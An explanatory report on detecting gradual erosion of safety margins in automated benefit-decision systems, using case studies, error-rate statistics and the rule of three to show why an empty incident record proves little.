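# Detecting a gradual loss of safety margin in automated decision systems with no recorded incidents

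## Automated decisions, errors and safety margins

An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly shapes, decisions about people. Public agencies use such systems to grant, refuse, stop or investigate payments and services. The systems range from fixed rules to statistical scores to language models, and all of them make mistakes. A *limit* is a level of error or harm, set in advance, beyond which a system must be changed or stopped. The *safety margin* is how far the system currently is from that limit. The margin can shrink for years through *drift*, which is slow change in data, rules, software, staff or use, while the agency records no incidents.

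The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Software can therefore be in scope even when an officer takes the final decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it is enough for the software to give the officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. The guide excludes software that only applies a clear statutory rule, such as a minimum age of 18. The definition given earlier in this report is wider and includes such software, for a reason that an Australian case illustrates.

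That case concerns a rule engine, which applies conditions that people have written in advance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* explains that the Australian framework, which dates from 2018, requires job seekers to complete set activities. Those who persistently fail to do so without a reasonable excuse can have their income support suspended, reduced or cancelled. In 2022 a change in the law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a payment. According to iTnews, in *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, the agencies left the largely automated system unchanged for over two years, and it continued to stop payments incorrectly. A program that only follows the law can therefore start to displace human judgment, without any change to its software, when a new law gives officials discretion.

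A risk score is a number that a statistical model, usually one trained on past cases, assigns to a new case. One of the Canadian guide's examples is software that estimates the probability of fraud in a financial transaction. The office picks a cut-off and investigates every case that scores above it. A flag can harm the person more than a refusal would, even though it only starts an investigation. Michigan deployed a model in 2013 to pick out fraudulent unemployment claims. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this led to false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000.

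One example of a language-model assistant is the tool Nevada is buying from Google for unemployment appeals. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes how the tool retrieves passages from a database of state unemployment law and earlier appeals and uses them to draft a ruling. A human referee must sign the ruling. State officials told The Nevada Independent (*Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*) that a draft could take five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without AI. The referee's check adds ten to thirty minutes.

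### A claim from application to appeal

Magesh and colleagues, drawing on their work inside Colorado's labour department, describe how unemployment insurance claims are decided in the United States. A worker files a claim and explains how the job ended. The agency notifies the employer, who may dispute the account, for instance by alleging that the worker quit without reason. An adjudicator then considers whether the worker earned enough in the relevant period and lost the job through no fault of their own. If the two accounts conflict, the adjudicator sends questions to one or both sides, which can take weeks. The adjudicator then issues a determination, which either side may appeal at a hearing before an administrative law judge. Separately, quality teams re-examine a random sample of determinations every quarter.

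Agencies can use software at any of these points. In Colorado, the researchers built a language-model assistant that suggested topics to follow up and drafted the adjudicator's questions. Adjudicators rated it highly, and its questions were better than those in the historical files. But in a randomised trial on real past cases, it did not improve quality or speed compared with working unaided in the same test environment. An agency that relied only on the old files and staff opinion would have credited the tool with an improvement that the trial did not find.

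### Wrongful decisions, incidents and near misses

The agency can make two kinds of error. A *wrongful decision* is a decision against a person, such as a refusal, a stopped payment or a fraud flag, that a correct reading of the facts and the law would not have produced. The person affected may have nothing else to live on. A *wrongful grant* gives someone, at public expense, a payment or service that the law does not allow.

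SNAP, the US food aid programme, has separate audits for households that received benefits and households whose benefits a state denied, terminated or suspended. The first audit produces a payment error rate, which the US Department of Agriculture (USDA 2026) put at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025. This rate combines overpayments and underpayments, so it does not measure wrongful grants alone. For the second audit, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives a headline figure of 44.5% for fiscal 2023, which includes late notices, unclear notices and missed procedural steps as well as inaccurate decisions. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases, and only that figure corresponds to wrongful decisions as defined above. Magesh and colleagues therefore overstate the rate of wrongful decisions when they write that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect.

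Seventeen per cent is still a large share, and the procedural faults also matter because a household that receives no notice, or cannot understand the one it gets, is less likely to get a wrong decision corrected. The National Employment Law Project, a US workers' rights group, discusses the equivalent federal data on unemployment claims in *A State of Improper Denial* (2025). It concludes that a high rate of improper denials can be a symptom of wider problems in how a state collects facts or decides entitlement.

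A *safeguard* is a check that stops an error from reaching a person or reverses it in time. Suppose the software misreads a payslip and proposes refusing a claim. If a caseworker spots the mistake before the letter goes out, that is a *near miss*, an error caught before it did harm. If the letter goes out and the claimant loses a month's rent, harm has occurred, but it counts as an *incident* only once someone has noticed the failure, attributed it to the system and recorded it. That may never happen, because the claimant may give up, or may win on appeal and a clerk may file the case under "new evidence supplied". Neither outcome is recorded as a software failure, so a lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that the system is safe.

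### The engineering idea of a margin

Engineers have long faced a related problem. A bridge that has never collapsed may be far below its breaking load or just short of it, so they measure the distance. *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization* (Hess, Dinh and colleagues, 2009) defines the margin of a nuclear plant as the minimum distance between a system's "loading" (what it has to bear) and its "capacity" (what it can bear).

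In practice nobody knows the exact point of failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003) therefore measures the margin between the regulator's acceptance criterion and the calculated value of the relevant quantity, such as the temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel. A plant with zero margin in this sense has reached the regulator's limit, but not necessarily the point where the fuel fails.

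The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) examines what would happen if Kori unit 3, a South Korean reactor, ran at 4.5% more power. Analysts simulated accidents in which the reactor loses coolant, with 59 runs for each sequence of events, and compared the peak cladding temperature with a limit of 1,477 kelvin. For a large pipe break, the average peak rose from about 1,121 to 1,133 kelvin, which reduced the distance to the limit by only 3%. But the results also became more scattered, so the margin measured in standard deviations fell by a fifth, from 58.8 to 47.1. For a small break, it halved, from 196 to 98. The plant would still have passed, because temperatures stayed well below the limit in every sequence.

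In benefit decisions too, the safety margin can shrink a great deal without any breach of the limit. Uncertainty about the current error rate also reduces the usable margin, because an office that knows its error rate only to within two percentage points cannot rely on the last two points before its limit.

### Three parts of a decision system's margin

The most direct way to apply a safety margin to automated decisions is to treat the error rate as the load and the limit on that rate as the capacity. If *e* is the share of refusals that are wrongful and *L* is the limit, the *error margin* is *L* − *e*, in percentage points. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses a closely related idea from aviation, the "target level of safety", which is a maximum acceptable probability of harm per unit of exposure, such as one sideways runway excursion per million taxi operations.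 For a benefits office, the unit of exposure is a refusal.

The error margin describes normal operation, but a system must also be tested against abnormal conditions. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a study of protection at the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, distinguishes the nominal margin from the effective margin, which is the margin that remains once something abnormal has begun. For decisions about people, the effective margin depends on the checks in place and the time available.

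The second part is the number of independent safeguards still working. Two independent checks that each catch half of all errors let a quarter through. If both rely on the same faulty wage record, they tend to miss the same errors, and the second adds little or nothing. Whether a safeguard still works is harder to verify than whether it is independent, and a check that catches no errors when tested should not be counted. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn of organisations that keep human oversight in name while losing the capacity to scrutinise what the machine recommends. Their paper is a perspective piece without new data, so it does not measure how common this is.

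The third part is the *recovery margin*, which is the time and means left to correct an error. The term comes from industrial control. In an example from *RISK* (2026), a method for auditing control systems, the level in a process is at 90, near the alarm threshold, and the safety boundary is at 100. The recovery action has ten units to work in, and a modest further deviation could use them up. For a claimant, the boundary might be an eviction date. Means matter as well as time, because a right to appeal is of little use without a notice the person can understand and a hearing officer with time to hear the case. The Canadian directive grades systems partly on this basis, with impact levels that range from reversible and brief effects at the lowest to irreversible and perpetual effects at the highest.

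These parts cannot be added into a single score, because percentage points of error and numbers of reviewers have no common unit. But one part can sometimes substitute for another. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, borrows from engineering the rule that more frequent inspection may supplement a thin margin where a large one is impractical. It is safer to assume that a gain in one part makes up for a loss in another only where someone has shown that it does.

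### The example agency

Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year with an automated decision system and refuses 10,000 of them. At launch, 2% of the refusals are wrongful, which affects 200 people a year and compares well with SNAP's 17%. The error rate is the share of refusals that are wrongful when the agency issues them, after any internal check and before any appeal. Its limit is 5%. Drift adds half a percentage point each quarter, so after *q* quarters the error rate is 2 + 0.5*q* per cent and the error margin is 3 − 0.5*q* percentage points.

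| Quarters since launch | Wrongful share of refusals | Error margin (points) | Wrongful refusals a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 3.0 | 200 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 250 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.0 | 300 |
| 3 | 3.5% | 1.5 | 350 |
| 4 | 4.0% | 1.0 | 400 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 0.5 | 450 |
| 6 | 5.0% | 0.0 | 500 |

The margin is 3 percentage points at launch and gone after six quarters. With 2,500 refusals a quarter, each quarter has only 12 or 13 more wrongful refusals than the one before. Over the first six quarters, the agency wrongly refuses about 490 people, compared with 300 if the error rate had stayed at 2%.

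### Why accuracy and compliance are different things

*Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that are right, and the example agency's accuracy barely changes as its safety margin disappears. Leaving wrongful grants aside, the agency wrongly refuses 200 of 100,000 claims at launch, which makes it 99.8% accurate, and 500 when the margin has gone, which makes it 99.5% accurate. Accuracy could even stay the same if better identity checks lowered the yearly rate of wrongful grants by 50 each quarter, offsetting the rise in wrongful refusals. After six quarters there would be 300 fewer wrongful grants a year, a third of one per cent of the 90,000 claims the agency approves annually. A manager watching overall accuracy would see no change while the number of people wrongly refused rose by 150%.

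*Compliance* means that the system meets the rules that apply to it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency set up its project because several modifications to a plant, each acceptable, could together erode the margin while the plant met every regulatory requirement. A decision system could also lose margin while complying with its rules. The 2024 text of the Canadian directive requires a human to make the final decision at the two higher impact levels, and Nevada requires a referee's signature. If pressure of work cut the Nevada referee's check from twenty minutes to two, the signature would still meet that requirement.

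Both distinctions are harder to apply when the parts of the margin move in different directions. Suppose, for this case only, that the example agency's software proposes 400 wrongful refusals a year at launch and human reviewers catch half, leaving the 200 that go out. The agency then buys better software that proposes only 150, and disbands the review team. The error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. This is a success by the usual measures, and the error margin has grown to 3.5 percentage points.

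Suppose a faulty update adds 400 wrongful proposals a year. Under the old arrangement, the software would have proposed 800 and the reviewers would have caught 400, leaving an error rate of about 4%, within the limit. Under the new one, 550 go out and the rate passes 5%, so the more accurate system breaches the limit after a fault that the less accurate one could have withstood. A lower error rate in normal conditions does not establish that the software is less prone to such faults, though it may be. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* makes the related point that greater precision in instruments does not by itself increase the actual margin against damage. Under the three-part definition, the agency has gained error margin and lost a safeguard, and it should report both.

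Conversely, harm can grow while the error rate stays constant, because harm is the number of errors multiplied by how long each one lasts. Suppose the example agency's error rate stays at 2%, with 50 wrongful refusals a quarter, and 300 people appeal each quarter but staff can decide only 250 appeals. After six quarters, 300 appeals are waiting, and a new appellant waits more than three and a half months before anyone takes up the case. The error margin is still 3 points, but if all 50 wrongly refused people appeal, they now spend about 180 extra person-months a quarter without money they are legally owed.

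The backlog first reduces the recovery margin. Once it is long enough, it also removes a safeguard, because an appeal decided after the eviction comes too late to prevent it. Real queues have far exceeded that length. Magesh and colleagues cite 2017 figures showing that injured US veterans waited five to seven years on average for their disability appeals, and that an estimated 7% died waiting.

### Who may set the limit

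Setting the limit at 5% means that the system must change once it wrongly refuses 500 people a year. That is a legal and ethical choice, which no calculation can make. Statistics can show whether the example agency is above or below the limit, and engineering can show what it would take to change its rate. Some would reject any limit above zero because each wrongful refusal breaks the law. Each person does keep the full right to a correct decision, whatever the agency's average. But the limit determines when the whole system may no longer run as it is, and an office with a limit of zero would have to close after its first wrongful refusal.

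Existing limits come from very different sources. In nuclear power, the regulator sets the acceptance criteria and may make them stricter than the physical safety limits. For SNAP, Congress set a threshold of 6% for payment errors, and USDA says that states at or above it will have to submit a corrective plan and pay 5, 10 or 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases as soon as October 2027. Under the 2024 text of Canada's directive, the department's deputy head approves systems at the second-highest impact level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves those at the highest. In Nevada, a contract requires Google's tool to reach a ruling that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten, although The Nevada Independent reports that the state wants the true rate to be somewhat higher.

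The contract is the weakest of these bases for an error limit. A purchasing agreement can set out what the state will pay for, but it is a poor place to decide how many people may wrongly lose an appeal, and a 10% allowance for error does not distinguish wrongly rejected appeals from wrongly granted ones. A legislature, or a regulator or minister who answers to it, has the authority to set the limit. The team that runs the system should not have that authority, because it will be under the most pressure to raise the limit as the error rate approaches it.

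The limit must also specify which type of error it covers. SNAP's financial penalties are based on the payment error rate, which covers only households that received benefits. If a state wrongly refuses a doubtful case, that case is left out of the rate and cannot lead to an overpayment. An agency that faces a limit on wrongful grants but none on wrongful refusals therefore has a reason to refuse doubtful cases.

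## What a record of no incidents can show

The example agency reaches its 5% limit after six quarters, and its incident record may be empty the whole time. A manager who takes the empty record as proof of safety is relying on three premises:

1. If the system had wrongly refused people, somebody would have noticed, traced the mistake to the system, reported it and entered it in the record.
2. The agency has used the system enough for failures to show up.
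3. The system and its surroundings will stay as they were while the record was empty.

These conditions roughly hold for a passenger lift, but they fit benefit decisions much less well. Everybody notices when a lift falls, the lift makes thousands of trips a month, and it will hang from the same cable next month.

### From a wrongful refusal to a recorded incident

The *recording probability* is the chance that a wrongful decision ends up as a recorded incident. From here on, *q* stands for this probability, not a number of quarters. Suppose one in five people whom the example agency wrongly refuses realise the refusal was wrong. In one in ten of those cases, somebody suspects the software rather than the claimant's paperwork. One in ten of those suspicions leads to a report, and a clerk files half the reports as incidents. Multiplying these four proportions gives a *q* of 1 in 1,000. The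 figures are invented, but they show that *q* can be tiny even when no single step is scandalous.

During the pandemic, California's Employment Development Department disqualified 3.4 million workers from unemployment benefits for not mailing in documents, while it could not process its mail, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022). About 200,000 of them appealed, and the appeals board overturned 78% of those disqualifications. The board therefore never reviewed about 94% of the disqualifications. The 78% rate can't be applied to the other 3.2 million, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but it would be very surprising if all of those decisions were correct.

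The official count was also too low. The department told the legislature it had disqualified 705,000 claims over the same period, about a fifth of the true number. It attributed the gap to how it had interpreted the reporting requirement, according to KQED's *Why Are California Unemployment Checks So Hard to Get*.

Tracing a failure to the software can be harder than noticing that something is wrong. The UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, introduced in 1999, produced discrepancies in branch accounts. The Post Office treated the figures as correct and blamed the people who ran the branches, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 of them. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses Horizon as an example of a failure during which every measurement in use still looks normal. Of the 36 publicly verifiable AI failures in the paper's collection, 53% were silent, meaning they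 came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. The collection cannot include failures that nobody ever found, so the figure does not show how common such failures are.

An empty record is decent evidence that no mass failure has happened, but poor evidence that the error rate is not slowly rising. A refused claimant, unlike a corroding pipe, has every reason to complain, so a large, sudden failure is likely to produce recorded incidents. In December 2020 the same Californian department suspended 1.1 million claims based on fraud scores from the company Thomson Reuters, and at least 600,000 of the claims were real, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2022-23 Budget*. Even with a *q* of 1 in 1,000, that many wrongful suspensions would produce about 600 recorded incidents. But drift at the example agency adds only 12 or 13 wrongful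 refusals each quarter, scattered among 2,500.

### Refusals filed under the wrong reason

Sometimes staff do make an entry, but it is wrong. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development pays one-off grants to people who urgently need food. 1News' *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* (September 2026) reported that the ministry had refused these grants more than 8,000 times over six years, recording as the reason that food was not an essential need. The ministry replied that staff had chosen the wrong code from a list in which some reasons apply only to other payments, and that a wrong code "does not mean the underlying decision was incorrect".

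Two earlier cases fit that explanation. In April 2021 a woman in Lower Hutt applied for a $20 food grant, and the operator refused because she had spent her last two grants on vet bills. Newshub's *Ministry of Social Development clarifies food is 'essential'* (2021) reported that the letter that followed gave a different reason, that food was not essential. In January 2026 the ministry told a Christchurch student that she had used up her $100 monthly allowance, then sent her a letter with the same wording about food. The Spinoff's *Ministry apologises after beneficiary told food 'not an essential need'* (2026) also reports that the ministry granted her food assistance four days after the refusal.

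The ministry may well be right that many of the 8,000 refusals were lawful, in which case the codes record thousands of absurd decisions that nobody made. But the codes cannot support the ministry's defence, because the ministry itself rejects the recorded reason in each of these cases. A reviewer would have to find the real reason in case notes or from the staff member before judging the decision. The Child Poverty Action Group, quoted in Waatea News' *FOOD IS A HUMAN RIGHT* (2026), thinks the scale of the problem points to something deeper in the welfare system. Only a fresh review of the cases could settle that. Meanwhile, applicants cannot contest the real reason for a refusal because the letter does not give it.

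The ministry also chose a denominator that made the error rate look low. It said that staff had used the wrong code in 0.094% of more than 8.5 million applications. But only a refused application can carry a refusal code, and the ministry approves 94–96% of food grant applications each year. If all 8.5 million were food grant applications, roughly 340,000 to 510,000 were refused, and about 2% of those had the wrong code, which is about twenty times the published rate.

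The fault was also not hard to find. After the 2021 case, the ministry said that the letter should not have been sent. It said the same in January 2026 and promised to remind staff about choosing the right reason. Each time it dealt with one letter, while its database held thousands of refusals with the same code. "Not essential" can never be a correct reason for refusing a food grant, so a search for food grants refused for that reason would have found them all. Nobody outside the ministry could see the total until 1News obtained the data under the Official Information Act.

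### The rule of three

Suppose every wrongful refusal is recorded. In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand published a simple rule for judging how much an empty record can then prove. Eypasch and colleagues later explained it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

If each case has a chance *p* of going wrong, it has a chance 1 − *p* of going right, and the chance that *n* independent cases all go right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

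(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/*n* after *n* cases with no events. Even with only 20 cases, it gives 15%, close to the exact value of 14%.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such series.

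For the example agency, *n* is the 10,000 refusals a year, not the 100,000 decisions, because a granted claim cannot be a wrongful refusal. With perfect recording, a year with no incidents would put the share of refusals that are wrongful below 3 in 10,000, or three people a year. The limit is 500 people a year, so this would be very strong evidence that the agency is within it.

A refusal leads to a recorded incident only if it is wrongful, which has probability *e*, and somebody then records it, which has probability *q*. With the recording probability put back in, the rule of three applies to the product *eq*, which is at most 3/*n*, so *e* is at most 3/(*nq*). If *n* = 10,000 and *q* = 1 in 1,000, the bound is 3/10, or 30%. After a year without a recorded incident, the agency cannot rule out that it is wrongly refusing 3,000 people a year.

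The 30% is a bound and not an estimate, and lower rates fit the empty record better. They do not fit it much better, though. The chance of an empty year is (1 − *eq*)^*n*, which is very close to the exponential of −*neq*, where *neq* is the expected number of recorded incidents:

| Wrongful share of refusals | Wrongful refusals a year | Expected recorded incidents | Chance of an empty year |
|---|---|---|---|
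| 2% | 200 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 5% | 500 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 3.0 | 5% |

An agency has an 82% chance of a year with no recorded incidents at its launch error rate, and a 61% chance at its limit. The first chance is only 1.35 times the second, so a year without incidents barely helps distinguish a safe system from one that has used up its whole error margin. The same is true of the gradual decline in the example. Over the first six quarters, the agency wrongly refuses about 490 people, and the chance that none of them appears in the record is 61%, compared with 74% if the error rate had stayed at 2%.

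Waiting longer lowers the bound only slowly. To bring it down to 5%, the agency would need 60,000 refusals without an incident, which would take six years. The drift would carry the system past the limit after a year and a half.

The agency does not know *q*, and the bound is inversely proportional to it. If *q* is 1 in 100, a year with no recorded incidents puts the wrongful share below 3%, well within the limit, but if *q* is 1 in 10,000, the bound is 300% and excludes nothing. There are ways to estimate unreported harm, but not from the empty record. The calculation also assumes that errors reach the record independently. If a single faulty rule causes most of the wrongful refusals, and it affects similar people who seldom complain, their chances of appearing in the record rise and fall together. A year with no recorded incidents is then more likely than the table suggests for the same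 average error rate.

### Why very low failure rates are so hard to prove

Engineers of aircraft software have faced a stricter version of this problem. Failures in their systems are obvious, so *q* is close to 1, but civil airliners are permitted fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how much failure-free operation can prove about such a low rate.

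They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and described an observer's beliefs about that rate before any testing with two numbers, *a* and *b*. If the software then runs for a time *t*₀ without failing, the observer should put the chance of its surviving a further time *t* at

((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*

For an observer who starts with no knowledge, in a particular technical sense, the probability that software will run for a further time *t* without failure, after running for *t*₀ without failure, is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). This is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of a billion further hours requires a billion hours without failure first, which would take about 114,000 years on a single machine. Littlewood and Strigini admit that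 this way of representing ignorance is open to dispute, but classical methods give results within about a factor of ten of these, while feasible testing falls short of the requirement by a factor of many thousands.

Debugging improves reliability more slowly as testing continues. In test data from one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 units after 74,364. The estimate grew less than fourfold while testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures are found and removed early, and the faults that remain rarely cause failures, so they take longer to find.

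A 5% limit on wrongful refusals is far above the failure rates in the aviation result, and an agency that could see its errors could easily measure them. The aviation result still matters to the agency for two reasons. First, when *q* is low, even a common error rarely produces a recorded incident. At the limit, one refusal in 20 is wrongful but only one in 20,000 produces an incident. Second, some failures of decision systems are rare and catastrophic, such as the mass suspension in California. An agency relying on its record alone would need about 60 years without such a failure to be 95% confident that a similar one will happen less than once in 20 years.

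### What prior evidence adds

The best objection to both calculations is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Hardly anyone who had tested a system before launch would find it plausible that 30% of its refusals are wrongful. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for using such knowledge openly. Their main example comes from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established contrast agent, a substance that doctors inject before an X-ray, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and see no reactions. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent.

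Winkler and colleagues instead started from the belief that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. Adding the 167 incident-free cases lowered that 95% upper limit to 0.11%. They also showed that no starting belief is neutral. Several standard ways of expressing "no prior knowledge" give upper limits from almost zero to 1.8% for the same 167 patients.

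Worst-case figures can also mislead because a cautious figure for one quantity can make a different risk look smaller than it is. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule-of-three bound on false positives gives her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while the three researchers' average expectation of the false-positive rate gives 5.3%. For the same reason, the example agency should not plan its appeals staffing as if 30% of its refusals were wrongful.

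Prior evidence can therefore justify confidence in a system, but a year with no recorded incidents adds little to it. Suppose that pre-launch tests leave the agency's manager 90% sure that the error rate is 2% and 10% sure that it is 5%. Such a year multiplies the odds in favor of the 2% rate by 1.35, which makes the manager 92% sure of it. Someone who began with the finding that 17% of SNAP's adverse decisions were inaccurate would still have reason to worry after the same year.

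A supplier's good reputation is weaker prior evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. Assuming no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so after nine successes in nine uses, the chance of failure is still about 9%. Combining a good process with a long run without incidents gives more confidence than either alone, but they found that the gain was not dramatic.

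### When the system changes

Tests and years without incidents are both evidence about the past. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, states as a general rule that evidence about one configuration cannot be presumed valid after a material change. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same view about software repairs. An attempted fix can introduce a new fault of any size, and they saw no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble.

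Taken literally, this makes the record very weak evidence. If the example agency updates its software every quarter, each version handles only 2,500 refusals, and the upper bound on the wrongful refusal rate after a quarter with no recorded incidents is 3/(2,500 × 1/1,000), or 120%. Even if every refusal were wrongful, there would be an 8% chance that nobody recorded an incident that quarter.

That is too strict for most updates. Correcting a typing error in a letter template does not make years of experience irrelevant, and engineers in many fields rightly trust a design that differs only slightly from a proven one. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two versions of a program are, and that in some large systems the next fix eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good. Leaving the software unchanged does not solve the problem either.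 In the Australian case the agencies did this while the law changed, so any year without incidents before the change was no longer evidence about cancellations after it.

### When a zero does count

An empty record is informative when the agency has tested the reporting channel and knows that wrongful decisions reach the incident record. The test needs decisions that are known to be wrong. Suppose that reviewers reassess a random sample of refusals and find 100 wrongful ones, 20 of which had already reached the record through ordinary reporting. Then *q* is about 1 in 5 and, allowing for chance, very probably above 1 in 8. A year with no recorded incidents would then put the wrongful share below about 0.24%.

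At an error rate of 2%, finding 100 wrongful refusals takes about 5,000 re-decisions, which already give the agency a direct measure of its error rate. The tested channel is useful afterwards, because it keeps working between samples. It also makes a lack of recorded incidents suspicious. With a *q* of 1 in 5 and an error rate of 2%, the agency should expect 40 recorded incidents a year, so if there were suddenly none, the first thing to check would be whether the channel had broken.

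California provides an example of what happens without such a test. Assembly Bill 302, which became law in October 2023, requires the state's technology department to compile a yearly inventory of "high-risk" automated decision systems. These systems assist or replace human discretion in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice. The inventory lists systems rather than incidents, but an empty inventory, like an empty incident record, leaves open whether existing cases would have been listed.

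The first report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), listed no high-risk systems. Officials had written to 204 agencies, and none of the 198 that replied had declared one. But those 198 included the corrections department, which was using a program called COMPAS to assess prisoners, and the employment department, which had suspended the 1.1 million claims in 2020.

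The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, explained the result to CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation. He said his department knew only what agencies reported to it, did not know whether or how they were using the software they had bought, and left them to interpret the law. The employment department would not say whether it still used the fraud scores, saying the answer could help criminals. Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, later asked for the data behind the report. According to their CalMatters commentary, *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail*, they received one spreadsheet, with a column headed "Is ADS used" and the word "no" for each agency.

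Such a "no" could mean that the agency had no such system, that it read the definition narrowly, or that the person who filled in the form did not know. COMPAS was in effect a test of the reporting channel, because the correct answer was already known, and the channel produced the wrong one.

The next report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six high-risk systems in use. Three belong to the corrections department, including COMPAS. Two are at the state university, which uses them to look for AI-written essays and cheating in exams. The sixth is the employment department's fraud detection system, also from Thomson Reuters. The jump from zero to six does not mean that California adopted six systems in a year, since the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using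 high-risk AI* (2026). KPBS also reports the technology department's explanation that it had examined the responses more thoroughly this time and had met agencies to question them about their systems.

Those meetings were good at removing systems that did not belong on the list but poor at finding missing ones. By its own account, the department interviewed agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Six of them then withdrew their entries, mostly for good reasons. One system was a cybersecurity tool, and two others were used for transport research and made no decisions about individuals. Agencies that had answered "no" could send in a late correction, but the report describes no interviews with them. Copeland and Glaberson name two candidates that are still missing, a tool that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people and a model that scores the risk of patients in the state's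 public health insurance. Whether the law covers them depends on how one interprets the definition, and the state still leaves that interpretation largely to the agencies.

Of the 175 agencies that answered the second survey, 171 ended up with no systems on the list. The department could have picked 20 of these at random and checked their software and contracts for undeclared systems. If it had found none, the upper limit under the rule of three would still have been about two dozen agencies with an undeclared system. Checking 60 and finding none would have lowered that limit to eight or nine.

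## How margins shrink before anything fails

An agency that cannot rely on an empty incident record needs to know where its safety margin is likely to be shrinking. Safety researchers have mostly studied this by working backwards from disasters in aviation, spaceflight and heavy industry. Three of their accounts have been especially influential, and they point to different places to look.

### Three accounts of slow decline

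In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described everyday work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation runs out of money, staff have more work than they can manage, or the work is no longer safe. Managers cut costs to stay clear of the financial boundary, and staff find easier ways of working to stay clear of the workload boundary. Both pressures push the work towards the safety boundary. Managers see their budgets every month and staff feel their workload every day, but people often cannot tell how close the safety boundary is until someone crosses it.

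Several layers of protection can make the loss of margin worse. If a plant has three independent safeguards and a worker skips one, nothing happens, because the other two still hold. Skipping it becomes normal, and people in another department may be skipping the second. Rasmussen doubted that adding margin would help for long, because the same pressures would use it up. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it.

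If Rasmussen is right, the signs before an accident can look like good news. In a benefits office, the cost per decision falls, reviewers clear more cases an hour and the backlog shrinks, while complaints stay flat.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them, but engineers who inspected the boosters after earlier flights found that it had. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers used a heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

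In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. Each time engineers found damage, NASA acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched again. The next review compared any new damage with what NASA had accepted last time rather than with the original design. A flight with damage might also be followed by one without, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Vaughan also describes *structural secrecy*, which Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarises as the division of labour keeping anyone from assembling the whole picture.

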